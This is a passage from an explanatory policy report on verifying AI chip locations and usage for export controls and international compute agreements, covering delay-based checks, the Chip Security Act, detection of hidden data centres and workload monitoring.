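A reply that takes 40 milliseconds could come from a chip in Shenzhen or from one in Johor on a congested network, because the message passes through the server's operating system and several internet routers, which can delay it. An owner can also slow the replies deliberately to hide a chip's location.

Network delays can only make a reply slower, so the authority can repeat the test and keep the fastest result. If even that result is too slow, the authority has a reason to send an inspector but no proof of smuggling. Treating every slow reply as a violation would mean accusing many honest owners. Raising the time limit to spare them would let cheats move chips farther away undetected, because each extra millisecond allows for roughly another 100 km of fibre.

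Avellar and Grunewald also warn that anyone who gains control of a landmark can falsify its measurements. The method depends on each chip's key staying secret, too. A chip in a shipping box can't respond, so a smuggler who diverts a server on its way to the data centre avoids the test. A register helps if it sets a date by which each new chip must first respond. Even a correct response doesn't reveal who is using the chip, so a firm in Beijing could still rent it.

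#### Cost and alternatives

Brass and Aarne's *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024) found that verifying location with software alone seemed feasible and fairly cheap. Writing the firmware, the basic software that runs on the chip, would cost under $1 million. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, the network would need 100 to 500 landmark servers at about $25,000 each a year. The upper estimate, $12.5 million a year, is only about the release price of 370 H100s. Developers have demonstrated the method on H100s, using rented Google servers as landmarks.

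Satellite positioning would be more precise, but its signals are too weak to penetrate a data centre and are easy to fake. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes another option, in which machines sold together keep confirming that they are still near each other. This would expose the theft of one server, but an owner who moved the whole group could still pass the check.

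Software is easier to deceive than tamper-resistant hardware. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* accepts this but argues that software would still deter large smuggling projects, which would have to fake the location of many thousands of chips. This argument is convincing when applied to commercial smugglers who want a quick profit, but a government could afford to develop a way to fake one chip's location and then use it on every chip.

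### The 5G proposal

Most of the variation in reply times comes from the equipment between the chip and the landmark. Rajaraman and colleagues, engineers at Texas A&M University, propose bypassing much of this equipment by building a 5G radio into the same package as the AI chip. The chip would communicate directly with a private base station at the data centre. A licensed phone company would run the station, so the chip's owner couldn't control it.

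The engineers simulated the system with a type of 5G connection designed for short, predictable delays. The gap between the fastest replies from chips at their declared locations and the slowest replies the system would accept was 2.6 milliseconds, compared with about 39 on ordinary 5G. At 100 km a millisecond, a cheat could keep a chip about 260 km of fibre farther away than declared and still have its replies accepted. The system rejected every reply from a chip 300 km away whose owner was passing its messages through an approved site. On ordinary 5G, it reliably rejected such replies only when the chip was at least 2,000 km away.

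The design also makes location a condition of use. Each successful check would let the chip keep computing for a short period. If the chip failed the next check, it would stop when that period ended and restart once it passed again. About one honest reply in a thousand would fail, so the system would flag a chip only after nine failures in a thousand checks.

Rajaraman and colleagues simulated one device on an otherwise empty network, whereas a real base station might serve thousands of chips. They haven't tested the planned comparison with the phone company's own records. The radio would also have to be built into new chips, so the system couldn't cover chips already in use.

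### How many chips to check

An authority that can't examine every chip can learn a lot from a random sample. Suppose an owner has declared 10,000 chips and 500 of them, or 5 per cent, are missing. The chance that 60 randomly chosen chips are all present is about 0.95^60, or 4.6 per cent. Sixty checks therefore have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing chip.

If only 50 chips are missing, the same confidence takes nearly 600 checks. The number of checks needed is roughly three divided by the missing share. For a given share, it depends very little on the size of the stock, so sampling is an efficient way to detect the theft of a large share of any stock, but an inefficient way to detect the theft of a small share.

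For denial, this is quite good news. A dealer who has sold a third of a shipment to China would probably fail within the first ten checks. A mutual limit has to find much smaller gaps. The next table takes the numbers of hidden H100s that would complete a forbidden training run in a year and supposes that they are missing from a register of 20 million:

| Compute threshold (operations) | Missing chips | Random checks for a 95% chance of finding one |
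|---|---|---|
| 10^27 | 79,000 | 760 |
| 10^26 | 7,900 | 7,600 |
| 10^25 | 790 | 76,000 |
| 10^24 | 79 | 740,000 |

BIS completes about 1,500 end-use checks a year across all the goods it controls. An inspector can examine many chips in one visit, but a hundred chips from one building are a poor substitute for a hundred from across the register, because the missing ones may all be from other sites. Delay-based checks have a big advantage because a landmark can query every working chip each day rather than a sample.

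The calculation also assumes that inspectors never mistake a replica for a real chip. If they recognised only half of the replicas, they would need about 120 checks instead of 60 to find a 5 per cent gap.

Ordinary breakdowns also make checking harder. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, which replaced about 0.45 per cent of them a year. In a stock of 10,000, that is 45 chips a year, almost as many as the 50 missing in the second example. An owner could claim that most of the missing chips had failed, unless the authority required owners to hand over failed chips.

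The same study is relevant to random returns, which Avellar and Grunewald expect to add only a small fraction to the replacements that data centres already make. At a single site with 10,000 chips, 60 requests a year would more than double those replacements. The expectation is reasonable if the authority instead spreads the 60 requests over all the chips in a country.

### The Chip Security Act

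The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would direct the Commerce Department to require some form of location check on exported AI chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. Senators added a companion version to their annual defence bill, according to Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations*. In November Hakeem Jeffries, the leader of the House Democrats, promised to work to keep the chip provisions in the final text, though the administration hadn't endorsed them, according to The Korea Times. By early December congressional leaders had agreed to include the measure, but Congress had yet to pass the defence bill.

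Senator Elizabeth Warren has described the aim as a rule that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged". The Chip Security Act may be weaker. The US House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), an amended text from July 2025, listed delay-based checks and periodic audits as options. An American company could instead certify that it still controlled all its chips, if the Commerce Department was satisfied that it did. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) describes the committee's version in much the same way. Eastland describes the December measure as requiring either location tracking or inventory monitoring. BIS might therefore be able to apply the law without using delay-based checks.

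The July draft would also have required licence holders to report credible information that a chip had moved, changed users or been tampered with. It would have let the Commerce Department record each exported chip's location and current user, which would supply the inventory that inspectors lack. The department would have had a year to impose the first requirements, instead of the original 180 days. In June, the US House of Representatives (2026) published a more cautious amendment, which would have had the department first assess possible methods and their costs.

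The Congressional Budget Office expects BIS to need ten more employees and $12 million through 2031. Ten people can write rules and process licences but can't inspect many data centres, so the estimate makes sense only if exporters and chip owners do most of the checking.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

While Congress debated the bill, Nvidia built a tool that partly serves the same purpose. Fleet Intelligence, which it presented in December 2025, is software that a data centre installs on its servers to monitor its chips. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) explains that the program reads operating data and sends them to a cloud service run by Nvidia. It works with the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and with the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, but offers attestation only for the newer two. Jacobs reports in *Nvidia's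 new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that the program can report where a chip is but can't switch it off.

Installation was voluntary at first, and Jacobs pointed out that a smuggler could decline. In November 2026 Nvidia reportedly began requiring the software from Southeast Asian cloud companies that wanted official partner status, which brings better access to its chips. On 30 November it extended the requirement to all "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI computing power) outside the United States. These companies will have to use the software to show BIS what chips they have and where, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. Nvidia also plans physical inspections after delivery.

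Nvidia says the software covers more than 100,000 chips. That is about 0.5% of the roughly 20 million AI chips in the world at the end of 2025, although many of the others are in the United States or come from other makers. Nvidia hasn't published a timetable or penalties for refusing, or said how it will verify locations during an audit.

The larger weakness is that the data centre's owner controls the computer on which the program runs and, as Rajaraman and colleagues note, can disable or remove the program. Nvidia would presumably notice if a customer's chips stopped reporting, and it could refuse that customer's next order. The threat of refusal should deter a neocloud that wants to keep growing, but it won't deter a shell company that plans to close after one shipment. Such a company may never describe itself as a neocloud.

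### The dispute over feasibility and backdoors

The chip industry has opposed mandatory tracking, arguing partly that it might not work. In July 2025, SIA and other trade groups asked the House committee for a full review of technical feasibility before any legislation. In March 2026, SIA, whose members include Nvidia, called the bill's requirements new, untested and potentially unworkable, according to Infobae.

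Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois and a co-sponsor of the bill, says, however, that Nvidia's representatives told him in private that of course they could do it. He was speaking in an interview with MIT Technology Review that Infobae summarises, and he added that they never put this in writing. Nvidia hasn't confirmed his account. One politician's memory of a private meeting is weak evidence, but Nvidia's later decision to require Fleet Intelligence makes his account easier to believe. Google also reportedly uses similar methods to track its own chips, according to The Decoder's *Lawmakers in the US support mandatory tracking of AI chip exports*.

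Cost is a weak objection to delay-based checks in particular. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology concluded in September 2026 that having chips signal their location was the cheapest of the bill's options, according to Infobae. This fits the other estimates. A landmark can test thousands of chips for little more than the cost of testing one, while inspectors need more time for every extra building.

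A more serious objection concerns security. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that mandatory location checks would introduce weaknesses into systems that depend on the chips, including American allies' systems. In a statement quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025), Nvidia similarly argued that hackers could also use kill switches, which disable a chip remotely, and backdoors, which are hidden ways into it.

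A delay-based check requires neither feature. The check reveals a chip's identity and its greatest possible distance from the landmark, but gives no access to the data the chip is processing. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, rejects comparisons with the Clipper Chip, a 1990s American encryption device with a built-in way for the government to read messages. The July 2025 draft stated that nothing in it directed the Commerce Department to require a kill switch.

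Still, any software that answers outside requests can contain bugs, and a rule that put the same software on every exported chip would put the same bugs on all of them. Independent experts would have to examine the code before anyone could say how large this risk is. Nvidia has accepted a similar risk with its own program.

Location checks may not stay separate from remote disabling either. Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require advanced chips to have a licence to operate and to verify it before connecting. The leases in the 5G proposal work similarly. Foreign buyers who fear that tracking will lead to remote shutdown can therefore cite these proposals.

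The Chinese government has raised this fear openly. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20. Transformer suggests that the Chip Security Act had fuelled the concern. Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors or kill switches. It also worries that tracking will reduce the trust of foreign customers, some of whom might choose Huawei instead. Huawei can't supply many of them yet, so the risk is more to Nvidia's sales in the 2030s than to its sales today.

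Under a policy of denial, Chinese distrust hurts Nvidia commercially but doesn't stop the checks from working in Malaysia. Under a mutual limit, China would have to let its own data centres respond to landmarks that the United States trusted, and it would hardly accept a cloud service run by Nvidia. American inspectors would in turn struggle to trust Huawei's chips, because Huawei would control the keys and the firmware. Visits and cameras avoid the dispute over software inside the chip, but they require both governments to open their server rooms.

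## Finding hardware that nobody has declared

Checks on declared chips all start from a register, so they miss any chip that nobody has entered in it. An authority can try to infer that such chips exist by comparing the number made with the number it has located. It can also look for the buildings, electricity and staff that a large cluster needs.

### Counting what is left over

The comparison resembles the IAEA's balance for nuclear material:

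*Missing chips = chips produced − chips located − chips scrapped*

In July 2026 Koopmanschap and Barten used Epoch AI's public figures to see how much hardware such a count could account for. Of 20.2 million H100-equivalents produced, Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to the companies that owned them. The other 4.5 million included 1.12 million attributed to China and about 3.4 million belonging to smaller companies and unknown owners. Far fewer chips had a known location, since Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres covered only about 15 per cent of the total, or some 3 million H100-equivalents.

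An authority with owners' declarations and Nvidia's sales records should be able to estimate the total much more accurately than researchers working from public sources. But an error of only 1 per cent, about 200,000 H100-equivalents, could still conceal two clusters of 100,000.

Errors of that size are common. In April 2026 Epoch AI corrected its estimate of the world total, which had been about a million H100-equivalents, or 5 per cent, too high because Oracle's Nvidia chips had not been subtracted from the "Other" category. A hidden cluster would probably fall into the same category. Estimates of how many dies TSMC made for Huawei through Sophgo differ by nearly a million. Chip failures add to the problem, since at the rate of 0.45 per cent a year that Avellar and Grunewald cite, the world would lose about 90,000 H100-equivalents a year. Millions more are in transit or awaiting installation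 on any given day.

The uncertainty is greatest for China. ChinaTalk reports that two independent studies both estimate the country's compute at roughly 2.8 million H100-equivalents, while Epoch AI's estimates of openly owned and smuggled chips add up to about 1.8 million. ChinaTalk considers its estimate accurate only to within an order of magnitude, mainly because so little is known about smuggling and remote access. A Chinese declaration of either 1.5 million or 4 million would fit this evidence.

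Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the 4.5 million, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for. They treat that remainder as a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster. The count is therefore useful for ruling out an enormous secret project, but not one of 100,000 H100-equivalents.

### What a site looks like from outside

Epoch AI's public catalogue shows what outsiders can learn about a data centre that nobody is hiding. Epoch AI says its researchers find candidates through news reports, satellite images and earlier work, then study permits and company disclosures. Its *Google Omaha*, for example, estimates that one site in Nebraska has 199,000 H100-equivalents and 237 megawatts of power for its computers. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* describes how permits for gas turbines also help. The AI company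 xAI installed such turbines across the state border in Mississippi to start powering its Colossus 2 data centre in Memphis.

Cooling equipment is the most useful sign, because chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat. Epoch AI estimates a site's power from the number and size of its fans, but TechSpot reports that the estimate can be off by a factor of two, depending on how fast the fans turn. At a site as large as Omaha, that error would be about 100,000 H100-equivalents. A state could therefore hide a large cluster inside a known data centre. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) suggests checking declared data centres for hidden rooms.

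Smaller sites are progressively harder to distinguish from other buildings, as Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison shows:

| H100-equivalents | Continuous power | Typical cooling | What has similar cooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Mostly much larger buildings |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Packaged air conditioning | Ordinary commercial buildings |

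A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits into about 2,000 square metres. A row of cooling towers beside a building that small is suspicious, because in the United States only 3 per cent of commercial buildings under 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 per cent of larger ones. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents does not need towers. A hundred fit in a single container, with cooling units like those on 43 per cent of American commercial buildings.

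Electricity records also become less useful as data centres get smaller. A data centre draws nearly the same power day and night, unlike most shops and offices. Pilz and Heim (2023), cited by Koopmanschap and Barten, estimate that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide exceed 10 megawatts, probably an undercount because data on China were missing. Investigators could check that many sites, though smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also have large, steady loads. Between 10,000 and 30,000 data centres exceed 0.1 megawatts, and the United States alone has millions of ordinary customers with similar loads. Investigators would also need the local utility's records, which a government hiding a data centre would be unlikely to share.

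Aircraft can photograph a building's sides and show details a few centimetres across, but they need access to the country's airspace. Radar satellites need no permission and work through cloud. Carnegie Corporation of New York explains how analysts can measure changes at a site by comparing radar images from different dates. This method could reveal construction. Seismic sensors can pick up the vibration of cooling machinery underground, but only from nearby, so they are better for confirming a suspicion than for searching a country. Intercepting internet traffic would probably reveal little, because most of the data in a training run stays on the cluster's internal network.

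#### The evidence for a limit near 10 megawatts

Koopmanschap and Barten use the term "enforcement breaking point" for the compute threshold at which a measure stops working. They put it at roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents for detecting sites that nobody is deliberately hiding. Investigators can find most sites of that size, mainly by satellite, but are much less successful with smaller ones.

The evidence for that number is thin. Much of it comes from one program, written by Joshua Clymer, that classifies satellite images. In its test, the program recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed the only four below that size, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 megawatts. One was a small university cluster. Since the test included nothing between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, the program's limit could be anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely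 on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

False alarms also matter in a nationwide search. If a program examined a million buildings and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of them, analysts would have 10,000 false leads to investigate.

Even with a reliable detection limit of 10 megawatts, more compute could be hidden below it each year, because newer chips do more work for the same power. Epoch AI projects that by the third quarter of 2028 the Omaha site will have 904,000 H100-equivalents and use 395 megawatts. At that ratio of compute to power, 10 megawatts would support about 23,000 H100-equivalents, compared with about 8,400 at the site's present ratio. Better training methods are also reducing the compute a dangerous model needs, so smaller clusters are becoming worth hiding.

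### Sites built to be hidden

A government that wants to hide a cluster can avoid many of these signs. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if they are actively concealed, though they consider the upper end difficult to hide. The range is largely a judgement, and they describe concealment as under-investigated.

Even a large site could stay off the electricity grid. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, and note that the reactors on some aircraft carriers can generate up to the low hundreds of megawatts. The site would still have to get rid of its heat, so infrared images might help to find it.

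Placing a cluster under the sea would make its heat much harder to detect. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, conclude that a well-resourced state could run 100,000 H100-equivalents this way, but only at great expense and with long delays, mainly because large training runs need constant repairs by hand. Monitors would be most likely to notice such a project during construction and maintenance, by watching shipyards and the small fleet that lays power cables. Teague and colleagues expect a cheating state to prefer an underground site or a building that looks like ordinary industry.

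The need for repairs also makes a secret site on land harder to run. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the cluster had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. If interruptions rise in proportion to the number of chips, a cluster of 100,000 would have one every half hour. Keeping it running would take regular deliveries of spare parts and technicians, any of whom might reveal the site. Scher and Thiergart think that within a year governments could start using spies, whistleblowers and interviews to look for secret AI projects. Baker and colleagues say suppliers of other data-centre equipment may also have useful records.

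Someone could hide an AI cluster in China without constructing a secret building, because the country already has many large data centres. It had 633 "hyperscale and large" data centres in 2023, according to *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025). From above, a hall of AI chips can look like a hall of ordinary processors, so inspectors might have to enter hundreds of known buildings. Some data centres are obscure even when nobody is hiding them. TechSpot reports that Epoch AI found sites that no news story, rumour or existing database mentioned.

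The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommended in 2026 that intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor AI compute without other countries' cooperation. The agencies' current ability to do this is secret, so public estimates of how much a state could hide may be too high.

### How large a secret project could be

The most specific public estimate of how much AI hardware China could hide comes from the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group. In July 2026 the group proposed delaying superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). It needed the estimate because its proposal, Plan A, depends on an agreement between the United States and China.

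A reader's comment on the group's follow-up post, *Additional research for Plan A*, quotes its estimate that if China began diverting chips a year before the agreement, it could hide between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. This 80 per cent interval assumes that both the diversion and American enforcement are competent. Applied to the stock of 20.2 million H100-equivalents, it gives between 20,000 and 283,000. The group's median is higher, at 1.5 million, because it expects the world's stock to be much larger when the agreement begins. That median leaves out the chance that someone later discovers the project.

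The assumption about American enforcement is demanding. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 3 per cent of the world's compute has been smuggled into China, more than twice the top of the AI Futures Project's range. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because many of the smuggled chips are probably in commercial use, where investigators could find them. The AI Futures Project says its members had different intuitions about covert projects and that it remains substantially uncertain.

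Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a writer who contributed to the proposal, is more optimistic about the consequences. It reports that the two countries could trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips through customer records and the size of most data centres, and that a secret project using the other 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to give its owner a decisive advantage. Rodriguez and Cox report that about 99 per cent of AI compute is in large data centres that owners could declare. Declarations could therefore cover much more than the 15 per cent in Epoch AI's catalogue, but only if owners declare their sites truthfully.

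How long a hidden project is likely to go undiscovered matters at least as much as its size. If intelligence services had a 20 per cent chance each year of finding a hidden cluster, they would have an 89 per cent chance of finding it within ten years. That is fairly reassuring if the cluster would take a decade to become dangerous. But 100,000 H100-equivalents running at 40 per cent of peak speed would complete a training run of 10^27 operations in about nine and a half months, and the chance of finding them before the run ended would be only 16 per cent.

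### Whether accounting can make up for weak detection

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three sub-problems, which concern new chips, monitored facilities and hidden capacity. They expect detecting hidden capacity to fail first. It succeeds only if the authority knows about every existing facility above the compute threshold. Unlike inspectors working on the other two sub-problems, those looking for hidden capacity don't know what they have to watch, and the number of candidate buildings grows rapidly as the threshold falls. Yet the eight proposals for international agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare focus more on monitored facilities than on finding hidden ones.

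Scher and Thiergart would rely mainly on tracking chips from the factory and would search for secret data centres as a supplement. They argue that the supply chain is narrow enough to monitor, whereas covert sites may be hard to find and several small ones could work together on a single training run. A complete register would show that chips were missing even if they were spread over many sites.

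These two views are compatible, since if a register records every new chip, only the older ones are left to search for. But a register that starts with the agreement can't show whether the initial declarations were complete. How much damage undeclared older chips could do depends on what the agreement allows everyone else to do.

Under Plan A, monitored projects keep adding chips. If the world's stock doubles every nine months, a hidden stock of 200,000 H100-equivalents shrinks from 1 per cent of the total to 0.06 per cent in three years, and the secret project falls further behind. If the agreement instead stops all large training runs, the monitored projects can't pull ahead, and the secret project could eventually train the most capable model in the world.

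The compute threshold matters just as much. A hidden site of 10,000 H100-equivalents would need nearly eight years to complete 10^27 operations, so an authority that could find every larger site would have a reasonable chance of enforcing a limit at that level. The same site would complete 10^24 operations in about three days.

Tracking chips from the factory onward therefore makes hidden hardware manageable under a high threshold, provided that the initial count is good and few new chips go untracked, but it doesn't make a low threshold enforceable. Astral Codex Ten acknowledges a similar limit in Plan A, which would stop working once a university's hardware could train a dangerous model, because anyone could then be hiding a few scattered supercomputers.

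## Checking what declared hardware is used for

A data centre can pass every location check while its chips do forbidden work, because matching serial numbers to the register doesn't show what the chips have computed. The same H100s can train a new model one week and answer users' questions the next, and both jobs consist of basic arithmetic.

Some rules can be checked without knowing what the chips are used for. If an agreement limits only how many chips a country may own, counting them is enough. A count can also rule out large training runs at very small sites, since 128 H100s at 40 per cent of peak speed would take about six years to complete a run of 10^25 operations.

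To enforce a cap on the size of training runs, inspectors have to know how much computation went into each model, including any done at other sites. A ban on training that still allows inference (running existing models) requires inspectors to tell the two apart, though they don't need to know what users ask.

Required safety tests demand the most verification. Baker and colleagues give the example of a rule that developers must test how much a model would help someone obtain weapons of mass destruction before deploying it widely. Inspectors would have to confirm that the developer deployed the same model it tested and that the reported result is genuine. *Beyond Training* (2026), which rates ways of governing inference, concludes that a treaty limiting AI capabilities would need verifiable test results more than any other tool. Even a genuine result can mislead if the test is poor, and Scher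 and Thiergart consider the science of testing models to be at an early stage.

### Shavit's design of 2023

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way to check training that later proposals still borrow from. It works in four steps:

1. While a chip trains a model, its firmware occasionally saves a snapshot of the weights in its memory and computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the weights change.
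2. The developer keeps a transcript of each training run, with the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the weights.
3. Inspectors choose chips at random, read their logs and ask for the transcript behind each snapshot.
4. On computers that both sides trust, they re-run parts of the transcript to check that it leads to the logged weights.

A snapshot without a matching transcript would point to an undeclared run. Random sampling works here as it does for missing chips. If a forbidden run left snapshots on 1,000 of a site's 10,000 chips, 30 random checks would have a 96 per cent chance of finding one.

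The transcript would also show whether a developer had used prohibited data, or whether the finished model exceeded an agreed score on a test. But the design doesn't cover consumer chips, and many older chips lack the security features it needs. Once someone has trained a forbidden model, copies of it can run undetected on ordinary hardware.

Shavit presented the design as a set of problems for others to solve. The central problem is proving that a transcript is genuine. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a review of 20 mechanisms, still places that proof at the research stage.

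### Re-running a sample and accounting for the rest

Inspectors can check inference in a similar way. They take a random sample of logged questions, run the declared model on them and compare its answers with the logged ones. Results from different machines may not match exactly, so inspectors have to accept close matches. A dishonest operator might therefore try to fabricate records that are close enough to pass. Baker and colleagues think further tests could catch such records, but list those tests among the unsolved research problems.

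Re-running 1 per cent of a training run of 10^26 operations would take a manageable amount of computing, about a month on 1,000 H100s.

A site's records can be accurate but leave out some of its work. To check for this, inspectors add up the work they have verified and compare it with what the chips could have done, a method known as compute accounting. At 40 per cent of peak speed, 10,000 H100s can perform about 3.1 × 10^25 operations in 90 days. If inspectors account for 95 per cent of that, the remaining 1.6 × 10^24 operations are too few for a forbidden run of 10^25 but enough for one of 10^24.

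At a larger site, an operator could hide much more computation within the same percentage. At Amazon's New Carlisle campus, an unexplained 5 per cent would amount to 1.1 × 10^26 operations a quarter. Honest operators' declarations can also differ from actual use. Scher and Thiergart point out that chips often repeat calculations to save memory, so a run declared at 10^25 operations might have taken 1.5 × 10^25. An operator could use that explanation to cover other work.

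### Measuring power and traffic

Chips already measure their own power use and activity, but the operator controls the software that reads those figures and could falsify them. An inspector's own sensor avoids this problem. It can also distinguish training from inference, because a chip's power draw drops briefly each time training pauses the main calculation to update the model's weights.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) tested whether the electric current a chip draws reveals what it is being used for. They clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other kinds of computing work. Their program separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, even for models it hadn't encountered.

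They then disguised training as inference in four ways, and tested each disguise against a program that had learned from the other three. The program caught at least 99 per cent of the training under three of the disguises, but only 48 to 88 per cent under the fourth. Adding a check for the drop in power raised the fourth figure to at least 98 per cent. The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent, so a three-month run would take between four and ten months.

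Inspectors can't anticipate every disguise, so Scher and Thiergart suggested using only permitted work as the baseline. An inspector reads the code while a sensor records the chip's normal pattern, and later investigates any departure from that pattern. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested this on an H200 in November 2026. The monitor detected all 188 periods of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

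That result is impressive but depends on the quality of the first recording. When Kimpson left idle time out of the recording, the monitor flagged nearly all idle time as suspicious. That failure is obvious, but if the operator secretly trains a model during the recording, the monitor can later miss training without raising an alarm. The experiment also used a model with only 168 million parameters and didn't test an operator who adapts to the monitor. Both studies used a single chip, whereas a large training run uses thousands.

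A meter for a whole building would be easier to install. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) develops a way to detect the regular rhythm of training in a site's power draw, but its data are simulated.

Network traffic is a separate source of evidence. Baker and colleagues propose devices that copy a random sample of the data moving between servers, so that inspectors can compare it with the declared work. Both sides would have to trust those devices. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record fingerprints of everything that enters or leaves a cluster, as raw evidence for later checks, without a processor that both sides trust.

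### Limiting the links between chips

Inspectors could instead make large training runs impractical. Scher and Thiergart propose dividing a data centre into pods of, for example, 128 chips. The chips in each pod would have fast links to each other but only a slow connection to the outside. A pod could run a large language model, since text questions and answers contain little data, but exchanging training updates with other pods would be slow. Inspectors would check cables and network equipment and wouldn't need to see any code.

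Suppose a pod produces 100,000 tokens (pieces of words) a second, at four bytes each. It needs 3.2 megabits a second of bandwidth to send them, so a limit of 10 megabits a second leaves some room. Sending one full set of updates for a model with 100 billion parameters would take 44 hours at that limit.

Better training methods are reducing this advantage. Ansari cites research that reduces the traffic needed for large-scale training a hundredfold, which would cut the 44 hours to 27 minutes. The parties couldn't tighten the limit much in response, because text alone uses a third of it, and images and video need far more. One pod could also complete 10^24 operations of training by itself, in about seven and a half months with H100s or just over three with B200s. The method therefore suits a high compute threshold much better than a low one.

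### Features built into the chip

The chip has the most complete information about what it computes. Secure boot allows it to start only with approved system software, which could log every job. Confidential computing runs an agreed program in a protected part of the chip and signs the result, without showing the data to the machine's owner. According to Baker and colleagues, the UK's AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined to run confidential safety tests.

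That pilot doesn't show that the method could withstand a hostile government. Intel reported that 55 vulnerabilities were discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing and related security technology. Ansari adds that current versions of confidential computing on AI chips don't support work spread over several chips, such as large training runs.

Other proposals would have the chip count its operations and stop at a limit. One design would spread 10,000 security circuits, each with about 40,000 transistors, across the chip. Together they would take up less than 1 per cent of an H100. Each circuit would periodically need a new digital licence and would disable part of the chip without one. Nobody has built a working prototype.

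A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, puts these functions in a separate processor beside the AI chip, inside a box that disables the chip if someone opens it. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version in under two years and fit it to existing chips. Whoever issues the licences could shut down another country's data centres, and Ansari expects many governments to refuse to accept that risk. Requiring several governments to approve each decision would reduce the danger but might let one rival block another's licences.

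### A data centre that both sides trust

Re-running secret work requires computers that neither side can misuse. Baker and colleagues would divide control of them between the two states. The inspecting state supplies and secures the machines, so it can trust the results. The inspected state guards the room that holds them and controls everything that leaves it, including staff and radio signals.

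For a safety test, the developer would bring in its model and the inspectors would bring their questions. Both would have read the program that runs the test, but neither would see the other's secret material. Only a short result, such as pass or fail, would leave the room. Inspectors would then compare the hash of the tested model with the hashes of models running in ordinary data centres.

A pass-or-fail answer reveals very little. A thousand of them contain at most 1,000 bits of information, while the weights of a model with 100 billion parameters fill about 1.6 trillion bits. A few bits could still reveal something valuable if an inspector chose the questions cleverly, so the developer would need some control over which questions are allowed.

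*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, proposes a main scheme that combines a jointly verified data centre with simple, specialised verification hardware installed in ordinary data centres.

### A site that declares only inference

Suppose a site with 10,000 H100s declares that it only runs existing models. The agreement would first need a register with the hash of every model that counts as existing. Inspectors could then interpret what they found roughly as follows:

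| Observation | Does it contradict the declaration? |
|---|---|
| Logged weights change gradually from week to week | Yes, because inference leaves weights unchanged |
| The declared model can't reproduce sampled answers | Yes, if the mismatch is too large to be a rounding difference |
| Thousands of chips regularly exchange data the size of a full set of updates | Very probably; copying a model to new servers would do this only once |
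| A chip's current matches no recorded work | Not by itself, since new software could cause it |
| Verified answers explain only 70% of the site's computing | Not by itself, but the rest needs an explanation |
| Power use is high and steady | No, because a busy inference site looks the same |
| The site switches to another model on the register | No |
| A customer uses the answers to train a model elsewhere | No, though the training may break a rule there |

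False alarms would be a practical problem. If every chip produced one every 8.8 hours, the rate in Kimpson's test, the site would have about 27,000 a day. That rate is unreliable because the test produced only one false alarm, and a busy site might have fewer because the alarm came while the chip was idle. Inspectors could also ignore isolated alarms and look for hundreds of chips departing from their normal pattern at the same time, as would happen in a large training run. They could then re-run logged work from those chips before demanding a visit.

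A site that passed every check might still be running a dangerous model or helping customers launch cyberattacks, because the declaration covers only training. Ruling out these risks would take a safety test or rules on deployment.

### What works now and what needs building

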